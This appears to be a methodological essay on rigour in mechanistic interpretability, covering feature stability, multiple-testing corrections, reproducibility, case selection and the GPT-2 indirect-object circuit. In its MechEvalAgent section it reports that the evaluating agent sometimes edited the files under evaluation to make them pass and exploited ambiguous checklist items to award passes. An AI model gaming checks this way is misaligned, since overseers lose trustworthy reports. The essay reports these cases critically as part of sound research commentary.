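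reappearance rate = other autoencoders with a matching feature / 95

The average rate was about 75%, but few features were close to it. Many reappeared in almost every run, and a smaller group reappeared in almost none. The 75% doesn't contradict Paulo and Belrose's 30%, because the two studies used different models, dictionary sizes and matching rules.

Removing the stable features damaged the autoencoder's reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable set was larger because unstable features are active less often. Automatic descriptions of unstable features tended to mention spelling and punctuation. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of these descriptions, compared with 11.3% of those for stable features.

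Different runs placed the unstable features in much the same region of activation space, so these features were not simply noise. Gerasimov and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise the unstable features of one autoencoder from their directions, and it worked about as well on the features of others. Features can be unstable even when the region they cover is identical. If one autoencoder has three features at right angles to one another, another can cover the same three-dimensional region with three other directions at right angles, none of which has a cosine above 0.67 with any of the originals. By Gerasimov and colleagues' rule, no feature has then reappeared.

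Subspaces therefore seem steadier than single features, but they are much less specific. "Something in this subspace concerns surface features of text" is a much weaker finding than "this feature represents ancient Rome". The unstable features were also spread over roughly 60% of the available dimensions. A random subspace of that size would capture about 60% of the variance in any other by chance, so a high overlap is evidence of stability only if it is clearly above 60%.

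A researcher who has found an "ancient Rome" feature should train several more autoencoders and report how often it reappears. Finding it in ten out of ten is not conclusive, because a feature with a true rate of 74% would do that about one time in twenty. If the feature rarely reappears, she can still study what happens when she strengthens that direction, since the network is the same and the effect is real. But she should describe it as one of several possible directions rather than as *the* feature for ancient Rome in the model.

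### Testing against chance

Even a result that repeats perfectly can be due to chance if the researcher chose it from many. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads. Suppose none of them has anything to do with landmarks, and she tests each at the usual 5% threshold. She should expect

144 × 0.05 = 7.2

heads to pass. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is over 99.9%. Seven heads are enough to look like a small circuit, and rerunning the code will find the same seven.

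The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 144 heads, each has to pass at 0.05/144, or about 0.00035, which keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of false positives among the heads that pass. Both require the researcher to report how many heads she tested, including those she dropped early.

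*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions of its brain that predicted the emotions in the photographs, because the analysis did not correct for the number of regions tested.

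The paper reproduces the mistake with BERT. It runs 300 sentences from film reviews through a version with random weights, and correlates summaries of the activations with whether each review was positive. Many of these summaries could appear significant without a correction. The figure marks those that did, and a correction should remove them. But a probe trained on the same random network also predicted the sentiment better than chance. This is harder to dismiss as luck, because the random network preserves information about the words, and words like "dreadful" reveal the sentiment.

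Correcting for multiple tests is not enough. With ten thousand prompts, almost every head will have a statistically significant effect, because hardly anything in a network has an effect of exactly zero. The researcher also has to compare her result with the result of the same analysis where the claimed mechanism is absent. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several such comparisons, including networks with random weights, networks with one randomised block, shuffled labels and partly trained checkpoints. Several of them need only a single pass through the network.

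Suppose she runs her analysis on B such comparison cases. Her p-value is

p = (1 + number of cases that score at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1)

With 20 comparison cases, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, just under 0.05. That is low enough for one test, but a Bonferroni correction for 144 heads would require at least 2,879 cases. The researcher can avoid this by comparing the best head in the real network with the best head in each comparison case. This is a single test that already accounts for the search across heads.

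A network with random weights is too weak a control for a claim about one head. It can't answer "Rome" at all, so almost any head in the trained model will affect the answer more than a head in the random network does. Testing the claim requires comparing the head with others of similar general importance, as Eftekharizadeh did.

The recommendations in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempt exploratory work, whose purpose is to produce hypotheses. The exemption is sensible as long as researchers then test those hypotheses on new prompts.

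### What happens when someone else tries

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a 2020 study in which different research groups got different results from the same brain-imaging data and research question. A similar study in interpretability could test how much results depend on the analyst by giving several teams the same network and behaviour, then comparing the circuits they found independently.

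The closest large check so far uses AI agents. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) introduces MechEvalAgent, which uses Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to evaluate interpretability research by running its code as well as reading the report. One agent receives the plan and the code, but not the report, and tries to reproduce the results. Another compares the new results with the originals. Withholding the report stops the first agent from copying the expected conclusions.

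They applied it to 30 research outputs. AI agents produced 20, half of them attempts to repeat known findings and half investigations of open questions. The other 10 were published projects by human researchers. Over 90% of the 30 had at least one reproducibility failure, and 80% had a coherence problem, such as a conclusion that didn't match the results.

Human evaluators using the same checklist found 87 problems. MechEvalAgent caught 67 of them and reported another 51 that the humans had missed. Agreement with the human evaluators fell from above 80% to about 45% when the agent could not run any code.

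In one project, an AI agent studied how a model completes acronyms and reported a correlation of 0.66 between the circuit it found and the full model. MechEvalAgent repeated the analysis and got 0.72. The new figure is better for the circuit, but the discrepancy exposed something readers needed to know: the original code had used only the first 20 examples, which the report didn't mention. In another project, the report said that the evidence "strongly supports" a circuit whose measured performance was −4.2% of the full model's.

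The headline figure of 90% needs careful reading:

- Two-thirds of the projects were the work of AI agents, so it isn't an estimate for published papers.
- The checklist counts a block of code that fails to run, and even a block that needlessly repeats another, as a failure of reproducibility. Humans and the agent agreed on the repetition check in only 30–40% of cases.
- Each project went through the evaluation three times, and one failure in any of the three counted. This rule makes failures more common, although the runs usually agreed with one another.

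The comparison with human evaluators is also weaker than it sounds, because the three evaluators helped write the paper and only one of them assessed each project. They also rated the quality of MechEvalAgent's reports, scoring them above 4.7 out of 5. Independent evaluators might have rejected some of the 51 extra problems. Bai and colleagues report that in early tests the agent occasionally edited the files it was evaluating to make them pass, and they had to restrict its access.

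MechEvalAgent is still a useful test of whether a project's record is complete, because another agent has to follow the record without help. It doesn't replace a fresh analysis, since the agent follows the original plan and will probably reuse any misleading prompts the researcher chose. The 20 problems that only humans found also suggest that people should check its work. In one, a report presented a neuron's score on a translation task as its average over the whole study.

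### Keeping a log and registering predictions

A good log, which Guba called an audit trail, has a dated entry for every analysis, including abandoned ones. Each entry should record what the researcher tried and why, what she found, and why she kept or dropped the analysis. If she switched from probabilities to logits after seeing that the probabilities didn't support her account, readers can use the log to judge whether she had a technical reason or switched because it suited her account.

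A log is more convincing if it contains predictions that the researcher couldn't have adjusted afterwards. *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* (Bugaud, 2026) proposes a procedure called Predict–Intervene–Validate. Before generating the test data, the researcher registers a prediction and a threshold for success. She then intervenes on the mechanism with proper controls. Finally, without adjusting any settings, she tests whether the claim holds in new conditions.

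Bugaud tried this on Elman networks, a simple older design that reads a sequence one step at a time. Of 15 candidate hypotheses, 13 failed to meet their registered thresholds. The surviving mechanism allowed accurate blind predictions about 300 newly trained networks. The rejections show why registration is useful, because a researcher who chose her threshold after seeing the results could have kept more of the hypotheses.

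The procedure tests claims about populations of networks, so someone who studies one network has to adapt it. An interpretability experiment can also take only minutes, so a researcher could run it first and then publish a "prediction" of the result. Medical researchers mostly avoid this problem because a drug trial takes years and is hard to run in secret. Interpretability researchers can solve it by registering the prediction before the prompts exist. A colleague can write the prompts afterwards, or a program can generate them from a random number that nobody knew at registration.

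### Stating assumptions and keeping the review open

Repeating an analysis won't reveal a false assumption that every repetition shares. For causal claims, Lin and Liu, whose audits found no dedicated section on identification assumptions, propose a five-part rule. Applied to the Colosseum heads, it would require the researcher to do the following:

1. Say in the abstract whether the claim is causal. "These heads make the model answer 'Rome'" is causal, while "these heads are active on landmark prompts" is not.
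2. Name the strategy that supports a causal claim, such as patching between prompts that differ only in the landmark.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with reasons to believe them. One is that the patch doesn't activate a dormant pathway. Another is that the logit difference measures the behaviour the claim is about.
4. For each core assumption, provide a test, an analysis of what happens if it is violated, or a statement of what result would count against it.
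5. Explain how the conclusion would change if an assumption failed. If the patch does use a dormant pathway, the heads can change the answer but may not normally produce it.

The fourth part matters most, but a researcher can satisfy it by describing a result that would count against her assumption, without ever looking for that result. The rule would be stronger if it required her to run at least one test. Lin and Liu ask for this when they summarise their position, but they leave it out of the detailed rule.

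Researchers also find errors after publication. Lan and colleagues propose continuous reviewing, in which researchers post replications, negative results, criticisms and unfinished work on a shared platform at any time. Much of this material already exists but is scattered across blog comments, chat servers and private messages. The platform would also record which claims depend on which others. If someone showed that a popular patching method was unreliable, the platform would warn anyone following a claim that relied on it.

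This would bring fresh analyses and failed attempts together, which would help with the problem that reruns of one study can't address. But people get little credit for checking others' work. Lan and colleagues suggest public portfolios of reviews and recognition for partial contributions. However, they don't yet have a community of users, so nobody knows whether these incentives would work.

### Do checklists create false rigour?

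Both proposals could encourage researchers to comply superficially. Lin and Liu consider the objection that their sections might become boilerplate, and reply that reviewers should distinguish real assumptions and tests from perfunctory ones. They also supply templates for each method, which make it easier to follow the rule, including without thinking. Lan and colleagues worry that passing a checklist can create a "false sense of rigor". They reply that guidelines should be minimal, open to revision and only one part of any judgement.

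Bai and colleagues found that MechEvalAgent tended to use the ambiguity in checklist items to award a pass, which suggests that the worry is justified. Human reviewers with a deadline may do the same. A checklist is best treated as a hoop test. A failed item identifies something specific to fix, but a study can pass every item even if the researcher asked a poor question or misnamed her components.

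A checklist item is harder to satisfy with empty words when it requires a number or a file instead of a yes. Someone who tried only one alternative can answer yes to "Did you check robustness?" but can't supply an "average overlap across 100 resamples." Each item in the list below therefore requires something a reader can inspect.

### A reporting list for a study of one network

| Report | What a reader can check | Criterion |
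|---|---|---|
| The main claim in one sentence, with the exact network, the range of prompts and whether the claim is causal | Whether the title and abstract claim more | Construct and external validity |
| Weights or model version, code, prompts, software versions and hardware | Whether a rerun gives the same numbers | Reliability |
| Overlap between circuits across at least 100 resamples of the prompts, and how often each component appears | Whether the circuit has a stable core | Reliability |
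| For a feature, the number of retrained autoencoders and the share in which it reappears | Whether it depends on one seed | Reliability |
| Results for each template, source of patched activations, measure and strength of intervention tried | Which choices change the conclusion, and why | Dependability |
| The number of components, features and prompts examined, with every exclusion | How much the search could have found by luck | Statistical conclusion validity |
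| The same analysis on at least one comparison case without the claimed mechanism, with the number of cases | Whether the result exceeds what the method finds anyway | Internal validity |
| Numbered assumptions, a test of at least one, and what follows if each is false | Whether the causal claim goes beyond the evidence | Internal validity |
| Dated predictions and thresholds, who wrote the test prompts and when, and every prediction that failed | Whether the account came before the results | Confirmability |
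| A log of choices and abandoned analyses | Whether the published analysis is typical of those tried | Dependability and confirmability |
| Who repeated the work, what they had seen beforehand and where they disagreed | Whether the conclusion depends on one analyst | Confirmability |
| A public place for corrections and later replications | Whether the claim still stands | Dependability |

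## Drawing conclusions about other models

Many papers find and test a mechanism in one model, such as GPT-2 small, repeat the analysis, and then draw conclusions about "transformers" or "language models". A single network supports two kinds of general conclusion by itself. Any other kind needs a reason to think that other networks resemble the one studied.

### What one network can prove

A single-model case study can support two conclusions about other models. It can show that a mechanism is possible, as with the transformer that adds by Fourier transform, and it can show that a universal claim is false. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *Five Misunderstandings About Case-Study Research*, uses Karl Popper's example that one black swan disproves the claim that all swans are white. He thinks case studies are good at finding black swans because things that look white from a distance often turn out to be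 black on closer inspection. In his study of city politics in Aalborg, Denmark, he found business leaders making secret deals with politicians to block competition, contrary to the economic theory he had learned at university.

Suppose someone claims that every language model that can name the Colosseum's city uses attention heads to move the city to the end of the prompt. One model that demonstrably does it another way refutes the claim. But failing to find such heads in a model isn't enough, because self-repair may have hidden them, and ruling out every set of heads takes far more interventions than finding one that works. A counterexample refutes only claims that allow no exceptions, so it wouldn't refute the claim that most language models use such heads.

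Flyvbjerg argues that researchers can often generalise from a single case if they choose it well. His example is the experiment in which a feather and a piece of lead fall at the same speed in a tube without air. The two materials are so different that a result true of both is probably true of everything in between, so the experiment didn't need a random sample of materials.

### Choosing which network to study

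Flyvbjerg calls a case chosen for this kind of reasoning a critical case. In one of his examples, a clinic that wanted to know whether working with organic solvents causes brain damage picked a single workplace that followed all the safety regulations, because any damage found there would probably also occur at less careful workplaces. This is a "least likely" case, which is good for confirming a claim. A "most likely" case is good for refuting one, since a claim that fails under the most favourable conditions will probably fail elsewhere.

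An interpretability researcher could reason in the same way about two-step answers, such as getting from Dallas to Texas to Austin. She might study the smallest model that can answer such questions, assuming that if it works in two steps, larger models will too. But a larger model has more room to memorise the answer, so the small model may be more likely to work in two steps.

Flyvbjerg made a similar mistake himself. He chose Aalborg because rational planning was unusually strong there, so if it gave way to power in Aalborg, it would probably give way anywhere in Denmark. Halfway through the research, he discovered that the local chamber of industry and commerce was also unusually strong. This made Aalborg an extreme case, so he couldn't generalise from it to other cities as he had planned. A researcher has to know a good deal about other cases to recognise a critical one.

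Seawright and Gerring (2008), in *Case Selection Techniques in Case Study Research*, describe seven ways to choose cases. Gerring's list of nine, in a separate article, adds the crucial case, which resembles Flyvbjerg's critical case. The table shows how six of these techniques apply to networks.

| Type of case | How to choose it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Typical | It fits a known pattern closely | A network of average accuracy for its size |
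| Diverse | Two or more cases cover the range of variation | One small, one medium and one large network |
| Extreme | It has an unusual value on one variable | The network with the strongest head of a certain kind |
| Deviant | It departs from a known pattern | A large network that learns a skill later than small ones do |
| Most similar | Two cases differ only in the suspected cause | Two networks trained identically except for their data |
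| Most different | Two cases share little except the suspected cause | A transformer and a network of another design, trained on the same task |

Most interpretability researchers choose a network because it is free, small enough to run, and familiar from earlier papers. Seawright and Gerring consider such practical reasons legitimate but say these reasons don't justify preferring one case to another. They advise researchers who choose this way to work out afterwards how their case compares with the rest of the population. This is difficult for networks because the population is poorly defined. Trott points out that existing models are not a representative sample of possible models, since companies and laboratories built them for their own purposes.

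Random selection doesn't solve the problem when the sample is tiny. Seawright and Gerring simulated a variable that ranges from 0 to 1 with an average of 0.5. Across 500 random samples of a thousand cases each, the sample averages had a standard deviation of 0.009. With five cases per sample, it was 0.128, so a single sample of that size could easily be misleading. However, *A Careful Look at Modern Case Selection Methods* reports simulations in which random sampling, choosing diverse cases, and choosing the cases with the most influence on an overall result did better than most of the other techniques, which were all purposive.

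Unlike political scientists, who can't create another country to study, interpretability researchers can make new cases. Training another small network from a new seed takes only a modest budget. A sensible plan is to draw seeds at random and deliberately choose varied architectures and training data.

### Generalising to a theory

Robert Yin, who kept the older validity terms for case studies, argues that such studies generalise to "theoretical propositions and not to populations or universes" (quoted by BetterEvaluation, a guide to evaluation methods). He calls this analytic generalisation and doesn't think it requires a case to represent a population. The researcher first shows how the findings bear on a theory, then uses the theory to identify other situations where similar things should happen.

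Some attention heads attend to the immediately preceding token. Trott suggests that they might be common because knowing the previous token helps a model predict the next one, and attending to it is a simple operation. This small theory applies to any transformer that learns to predict ordinary text. It also implies that such heads should be missing from a transformer trained on text with its tokens in random order, because that model should have no use for them.

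The second prediction matters because researchers can use it to test the theory's limits. *Inductive, analogical, and communicative generalization* explains that, on Yin's approach, later case studies should include some where a researcher might expect the hypothesis to fail. According to BetterEvaluation's summary of his encyclopedia entry, Yin says that analytic generalisations become stronger when researchers collect evidence on rival hypotheses and when further cases agree.

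A claim that a mechanism appears in "similar" models is weak if it doesn't define "similar". A researcher who finds attention heads that move city information in GPT-2 small could call every transformer similar, then say Llama isn't similar if the heads turn out to be missing there. She should therefore state the theory's scope before anyone looks at the next model. Joshi and colleagues recommend borrowing from the study of causal transportability, which asks when a causal conclusion carries over from one setting to another. The researcher would list the differences between the two networks and explain why each one shouldn't affect the mechanism.

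### The argument for studying one patient

Neuropsychologists have argued about a very similar problem since the 1980s. They study people with brain damage to learn how the undamaged mind works. For example, some patients can read familiar words but not invented ones like "blem", which suggests that the mind has separate ways of reading the two.

*On drawing inferences about the structure of normal cognitive systems* (Caramazza, 1986) and *The case for single-patient studies* (Caramazza and McCloskey, 1988) defended studying brain-injured patients one at a time. One argument against averaging over patients is that no two injuries are alike. Suppose one patient reads 95% of irregular words such as "yacht" and 15% of invented words, while another has the reverse pattern. Their average is 55% on both, which describes neither patient and hides the evidence for two ways of reading.

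The defence relies on several assumptions. Two of them matter most for networks:

- **Universality.** All normal minds have the same basic organisation, so what one patient reveals applies to everyone.
- **Transparency.** A damaged mind is a normal mind with something missing, and has not reorganised itself into something new.

Critics object to the assumption of universality because people may have differed from one another before their injuries. Defenders can reply that group studies need the assumption too, since averaging brain scans from twenty people makes little sense if their brains are organised in twenty different ways.

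Two GPT-2 small networks trained from different seeds have the same architecture in the machine learning sense, which is the layout of layers and heads before training. This doesn't guarantee universality, which concerns architecture in the neuropsychological sense, the organisation of the working system. A network has that organisation only after training, and training from different starting points can produce different mechanisms.

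The assumptions of transparency and universality are easier to check in neural networks than in patients. Self-repair violates transparency, but a researcher can measure it by comparing the damaged network with the intact original. Neuropsychologists rarely have a record of how a patient's mind worked before the injury. They also have to assume universality before drawing any general conclusion from a patient, whereas interpretability researchers can usually test it by training more networks and looking for the mechanism in each.

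### Two ways to add on a clock

In one such experiment, reported in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out in detail how a small transformer adds numbers on a clock face. The model represents each number as a position on a circle and multiplies the coordinates of two positions to get the position of their sum. It does this on several circles at once, with the numbers arranged differently on each.

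In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Ziqian Zhong and colleagues trained close variants of this network and found a second algorithm. They called the original the Clock and the new one the Pizza. The Pizza algorithm averages the two positions instead of multiplying their coordinates. To add 1 and 3 on an ordinary clock, for example, the midpoint between them lies in the direction of 2 o'clock, and doubling 2 gives the sum, 4.

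For inputs a and b on a circle of p numbers, the two algorithms score a possible answer c roughly as follows, where w = 2π/p:

Clock: score(c) = cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: score(c) = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Both algorithms give the highest score to the right answer, but the Pizza score shrinks as the inputs move apart. The extra factor is 0.87 for 1 and 3, and 0 for 11 and 5, which also add up to 4 on a clock. Because 11 and 5 are directly opposite each other, their midpoint is the centre of the circle, which has no direction. The network has to rely on its other circles, where the same two numbers are not opposite.

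The networks were a good example of what Seawright and Gerring call most similar cases. A standard transformer tended to use the Clock algorithm, while one whose attention the researchers had fixed to weight all tokens equally used the Pizza. Few people who had read only the first study would have guessed that this difference in attention would change the algorithm.

How well the first study's conclusion generalises depends on its wording. Both designs fit the
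description "networks add on a clock by placing numbers on circles", but only one fits "they multiply the coordinates". *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, the 2025 paper that replaced exact cosets with approximate ones, argues that the various solutions are versions of a single abstract algorithm. If so, one description covers them all, but it is less informative about any one of them. For example, we couldn't tell from it alone whether a network's score for the right answer depends on how far apart the inputs are.

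### Five ways for two mechanisms to correspond

A researcher who looks for a mechanism in a second network has to decide what would count as finding it. Trott proposes five kinds of correspondence:

| Correspondence | What it would mean for heads that move the city |
|---|---|
| Functional | Both networks have heads that do this job |
| Positional | The heads are in the same layer, or at the same relative depth |
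| Developmental | The heads appear at a similar point in training |
| Relational | The heads interact with other components in the same way, such as reading from heads that identify the landmark |
| Configurational | The heads occupy a similar region of weight space or activation space |

Trott regards functional correspondence as the minimum, and probably the only kind that is strictly necessary. The others show how far the similarity extends.

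His study of previous-token heads tested two of the five. He ran nine seeds of each of four sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, on ten English stories of about a thousand words each. For each head h and each sentence of n tokens, he calculated

R(h) = [1 / (n − 1)] × Σ A(i, i − 1)

where the sum runs from the second token to the last, and A(i, i − 1) is the share of its attention that the head directs from token i to the token before it. He repeated this at 16 checkpoints to see when heads with high scores developed.

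A single curve of the highest score against training time explained 95% of the variance across all sizes and seeds. According to that curve, the heads develop between steps 512 and 2,000 of a 143,000-step training run. In larger models, the heads tended to appear slightly earlier, and the score rose more steeply to a higher peak. The heads' location was less predictable. In the smallest model, they were sometimes in layer 3 and sometimes in layer 4, and positions varied even more between models of different sizes.

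However, consistency in timing is hard to compare with consistency in position. Steps 512 to 2,000 cover only 1% of the training run, but step 2,000 is almost four times as late as step 512. Layers 3 and 4 are adjacent, but in a six-layer model they are a sixth of the network apart.

He also reports that the curves for two seeds of the same model size had an average correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.95 for models of different sizes. Almost any two curves that start low, rise steeply at around the same time and then level off would be highly correlated, so these figures are weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than they might seem.

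Trott points out that the study measures only where heads attend, not what their attention contributes to the model's predictions. It therefore shows only that the same attention pattern develops across seeds. Showing that the heads also have the same function would require ablating them in each network.

### Neurons, circuits and algorithms

Other comparisons suggest that networks are more alike in what their mechanisms do than in which components implement them. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), Wes Gurnee and colleagues compared neurons in five GPT-2 networks trained from different random seeds. Only 1–5% of neurons had counterparts in the other networks that were consistently active on the same inputs. A finding about a randomly chosen neuron will therefore probably not transfer, even to the same model trained from another seed.

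Two networks could represent the same features but spread them across neurons differently, so this result doesn't mean that 95% of what the networks learned was different. Gurnee and colleagues also found that the shared neurons usually had clear interpretations. Researchers who choose neurons because they are easy to interpret may therefore pick ones that generalise unusually well, which would make them a poor guide to the other neurons.

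*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), by Curt Tigges and colleagues, compared circuits for several simple tasks in Pythia models of different sizes. As Trott reports, the circuits developed along similar paths across these models. Tigges and colleagues also found that the heads doing a particular job could change during training while the overall algorithm stayed the same. A list of heads can therefore become outdated within a single network even if the description of the algorithm still holds.

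Even descriptions of algorithms don't always transfer between networks trained on the same task. Some group-multiplication networks did not fit the combined account, and a researcher who had analysed only a network that fitted it would not have known that others differed.

### How much a few more seeds can show

Suppose a researcher finds her mechanism in every one of n randomly drawn seeds. If a share q of all seeds lacks the mechanism, the chance of this result is

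(1 − q)ⁿ

The largest share that is still reasonably compatible with her result, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the one for which this chance equals 5%:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Seeds examined, all with the mechanism | Upper bound on the share of seeds without it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 9 | 28% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

If the mechanism is found in one seed, it could still be missing from up to 95% of other networks of the same design. The first few additional seeds help a lot, but ruling out a 10% exception rate takes 29 seeds in total, all with the mechanism. With nine seeds, the upper bound on the exception rate is 28% if all of them have the mechanism and about 43% if one lacks it.

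If all 36 networks have Trott's previous-token heads, the nine seeds at each Pythia size give an upper bound of 28% on the share of networks of that size without them. The bound on the average share across the four sizes is 8%. Neither figure applies to a larger Pythia model or to Llama, because the seeds are samples of only those four Pythia designs.

The calculation also assumes that the seeds are random and that the researcher fixed her definition of the mechanism before looking. If she discards training runs that went badly, she may be discarding the exceptions. If she loosens the definition whenever a network doesn't fit it, the bound will be meaningless, because she will find the mechanism in every network.

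Researchers can't feasibly train 29 copies of a commercial language model, but they can train that many toy networks to do modular addition, and toy networks are also where the need to generalise is greatest.

### The author's evidence and the reader's judgement

External validity requires the author to show that a finding generalises, while transferability leaves readers to judge whether it does. *Optimizing qualitative methods in implementation research* recommends transferability for qualitative studies because their samples are rarely random. Ruzzene similarly wants researchers to ask how comparable two cases are rather than how typical one of them is.

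*Transferability in three dimensions (3D)* (Brown, Stalmeijer and O'Brien, 2025) divides transferability into three parts. Applicability is whether findings are useful in another context. Theoretical engagement is how a study uses and develops theory, and it overlaps with Yin's analytic generalisation. Resonance is whether readers connect the findings emotionally with their own experience. Resonance isn't evidence about a network, though it may matter to a nurse reading about other nurses. Researchers might find an explanation satisfying because it resembles how they would solve the problem, even if the network solves it differently.

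To judge transferability, readers need a thick description. For a network, it should include at least the following:

| What to describe | Why it matters to someone with another network |
|---|---|
| Architecture, including any unusual restrictions | Fixing the attention was enough to change how a network added on a clock |
| Training data, including languages and sources | A model that has read little about landmarks may have no city for the heads to move |
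| Training method and length, and any later fine-tuning | Fine-tuning changes the weights that the study describes |
| Seed, and how many other runs the researchers tried or discarded | Previous-token heads appeared in different layers in different seeds |
| Checkpoint | Previous-token heads had barely begun to form by step 500 |
| Prompts, including templates and exclusions | Different templates can activate different circuits |

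Even a complete description of the studied model may not be enough for a reader to judge whether the findings apply to another model. A teacher who reads about a school can compare it with her own because she has seen how her school works. Someone with a different language model may know its architecture and training data in detail but nothing about its mechanisms. She also can't tell which differences between the models matter. Before Zhong and colleagues' experiments, a reader could have known that two networks differed in their attention and had no reason to expect different algorithms.

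Authors can solve much of this problem by publishing a test that works on other networks. They would define the mechanism by its function, set a threshold for counting it as present, and provide code that doesn't depend on layer or head numbers. Readers could then check their own models for the mechanism instead of guessing from a description. If many published their results, other researchers could combine them. Brown and colleagues note that Lincoln and Guba themselves later replaced transferability with "cumulation", the combining of similar studies. This approach may suit research on networks better than research on schools.

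### When each standard is enough

A case study of one network can show that a mechanism is possible, or that a universal claim is false, without evidence from other networks. It needs strong internal validity, because the conclusion fails if the account of that network is wrong.

A thick description is enough when the paper's claims are limited to the network it studied and readers can run the test on their own models. When only one such network exists and researchers can't afford to train another, a thick description is also the most they can offer, and they should name the network in the title and abstract. Outsiders can't rely on transferability at all for most commercial models, because companies publish neither the weights nor a full account of the training data.

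A claim about all networks of one design requires training networks from several seeds and reporting how many had the mechanism. A claim about "language models" also requires testing networks that differ in architecture, size and training data. The author has to provide this evidence rather than leave readers to judge whether the finding applies to other models, because the title already makes that claim.

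Anyone who needs to know about a specific new model should test that model whenever possible. Trott considers the objection that automated tools will make generalisation unnecessary by finding circuits in each new model. He replies that researchers would still need a theory to describe how the models resemble one another. Researchers do need such a theory, but a company deciding whether last year's safety analysis holds for this year's model should repeat the analysis, even if the mechanism has generalised well so far.

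## A worked appraisal: the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) call the indirect-object circuit the most studied circuit in any language model. That makes it a good subject for a full appraisal, because we can compare what an appraiser could have noticed in 2022 with what other researchers later found.

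### The task and the proposed algorithm

Wang and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object. They built the prompts from 15 templates, each in two name orders, and drew the names at random from a list of 100. Over 100,000 prompts, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average difference of 3.56.

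"Interpretability in the Wild" claims that GPT-2 small identifies the indirect object in three steps: it finds the names, discards any name that occurs twice, and outputs the one that is left. The paper attributes these steps to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which it groups into seven classes.

| Class | Heads | What they do in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
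| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | At the second "John", look back to the first and signal that the name is a repeat |
| Induction heads | 4 | Send the same signal by another route, using what the previous-token heads copied |
| S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | 4 | Pass the signal to the end of the prompt and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | 3 | Attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
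| Negative name movers | 2 | Attend to the same name but lower its score |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Take over the copying when researchers ablate the name movers |

The circuit contains only attention heads, and the tests leave all the MLP layers running. The heads depend on those layers. When Wang and colleagues ablated every MLP layer after the first, the logit difference fell to −1.1, so "John" had the higher logit.

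### How they found the heads

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output using path patching, a form of activation patching they introduced. They replaced one head's output with its output on a sentence containing three unrelated names, but only along paths that reached a chosen destination without passing through another head. If this lowered the logit difference, the head was sending useful information to that destination. They first found the heads that directly affected the final scores, then the heads that influenced where those heads attended, and so on back to the names.

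They also tested what each class of head did. For the name movers, they took the model's internal state at a name, passed it through each head's weights, and checked whether the same name appeared among the top five predictions. The name appeared in over 95% of cases, compared with under 20% for an average head.

The best evidence concerns the S-inhibition heads. Wang and colleagues thought these heads sent two signals, one for which name was the repeat and one for where it first occurred. They built prompts in which one or both signals were wrong and patched the heads' outputs from those prompts into the original ones. The logit difference was roughly

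2.31 × position signal + 0.99 × name signal

where each signal is 1 if correct and −1 if reversed, and the name signal is 0 if it belongs to an unrelated name. With both signals reversed, the formula gives −3.30 and the measured value was −3.16. The model chose "John" almost as strongly as it had chosen "Mary" before. They fitted the formula to these same measurements, so the close match isn't a successful forecast, but mere damage to the model would be unlikely to reverse its answer so completely.

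### The scores in the original paper

Ablating everything outside the circuit lowered the logit difference by 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance. A simpler 13-head circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the model's logit difference, so it is the better circuit if faithfulness is the only criterion.

The argument for the larger circuit depends on completeness. When Wang and colleagues removed random groups or whole classes of heads, the larger circuit continued to behave like the model, and the smaller one did not. But their greedy search found groups whose removal left a gap of up to 3.09 between the larger circuit and the model, which is 87% of the model's logit difference. The gaps for the smaller circuit were about as large. The groups mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues could not say what their circuit was missing.

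On minimality, "Interpretability in the Wild" reports that removing any head in the circuit changes the score by at least 1% of the model's logit difference, once a suitable group of other heads has been removed. Two of the backup heads barely pass, with a change of 0.04.

The appendix's table of minimality results contains two oddities. Head 9.6 (head 6 in layer 9) is one of the three name movers, yet removing it after the other two *raised* the circuit's score from 1.91 to 2.11. It passes the test because the test measures only the size of the change, but removing a head that copies the right name should lower the score. The table's first row also gives the circuit's score before any removal as 2.62, which is 74% of the model's score, not 87%. The two percentages may come from different samples of prompts, but a reader can't tell.

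Wang and colleagues are open about the larger problems. They say in the introduction that their circuit fails the most challenging tests, and they list checks they didn't have time to run on the duplicate-token and induction heads.

### How the score depends on the ablation

Miller and colleagues measured the circuit's faithfulness again, changing one choice at a time.

| Change to the original test | Effect on the score |
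|---|---|
| Ablate connections between heads instead of whole heads | Much higher, with a median well over 100% |
| Replace activations with those from another prompt instead of an average | Lower, though not significantly so when ablating connections |
| Ignore the token positions that the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Compute the replacement average from more prompts | Higher |
| Test only prompts that name the subject first | Higher than for prompts that name the indirect object first |
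| Compute a percentage for each prompt, then average | Higher |

The first change is the biggest problem for the original paper. Wang and colleagues describe a circuit of particular connections at particular token positions, so Miller and colleagues consider ablating connections the best test of that hypothesis. But the 87% comes from ablating whole heads. A score over 100% means that the circuit gives the right name a larger lead than the full model does, so the ablation must have removed something that normally reduces that lead.

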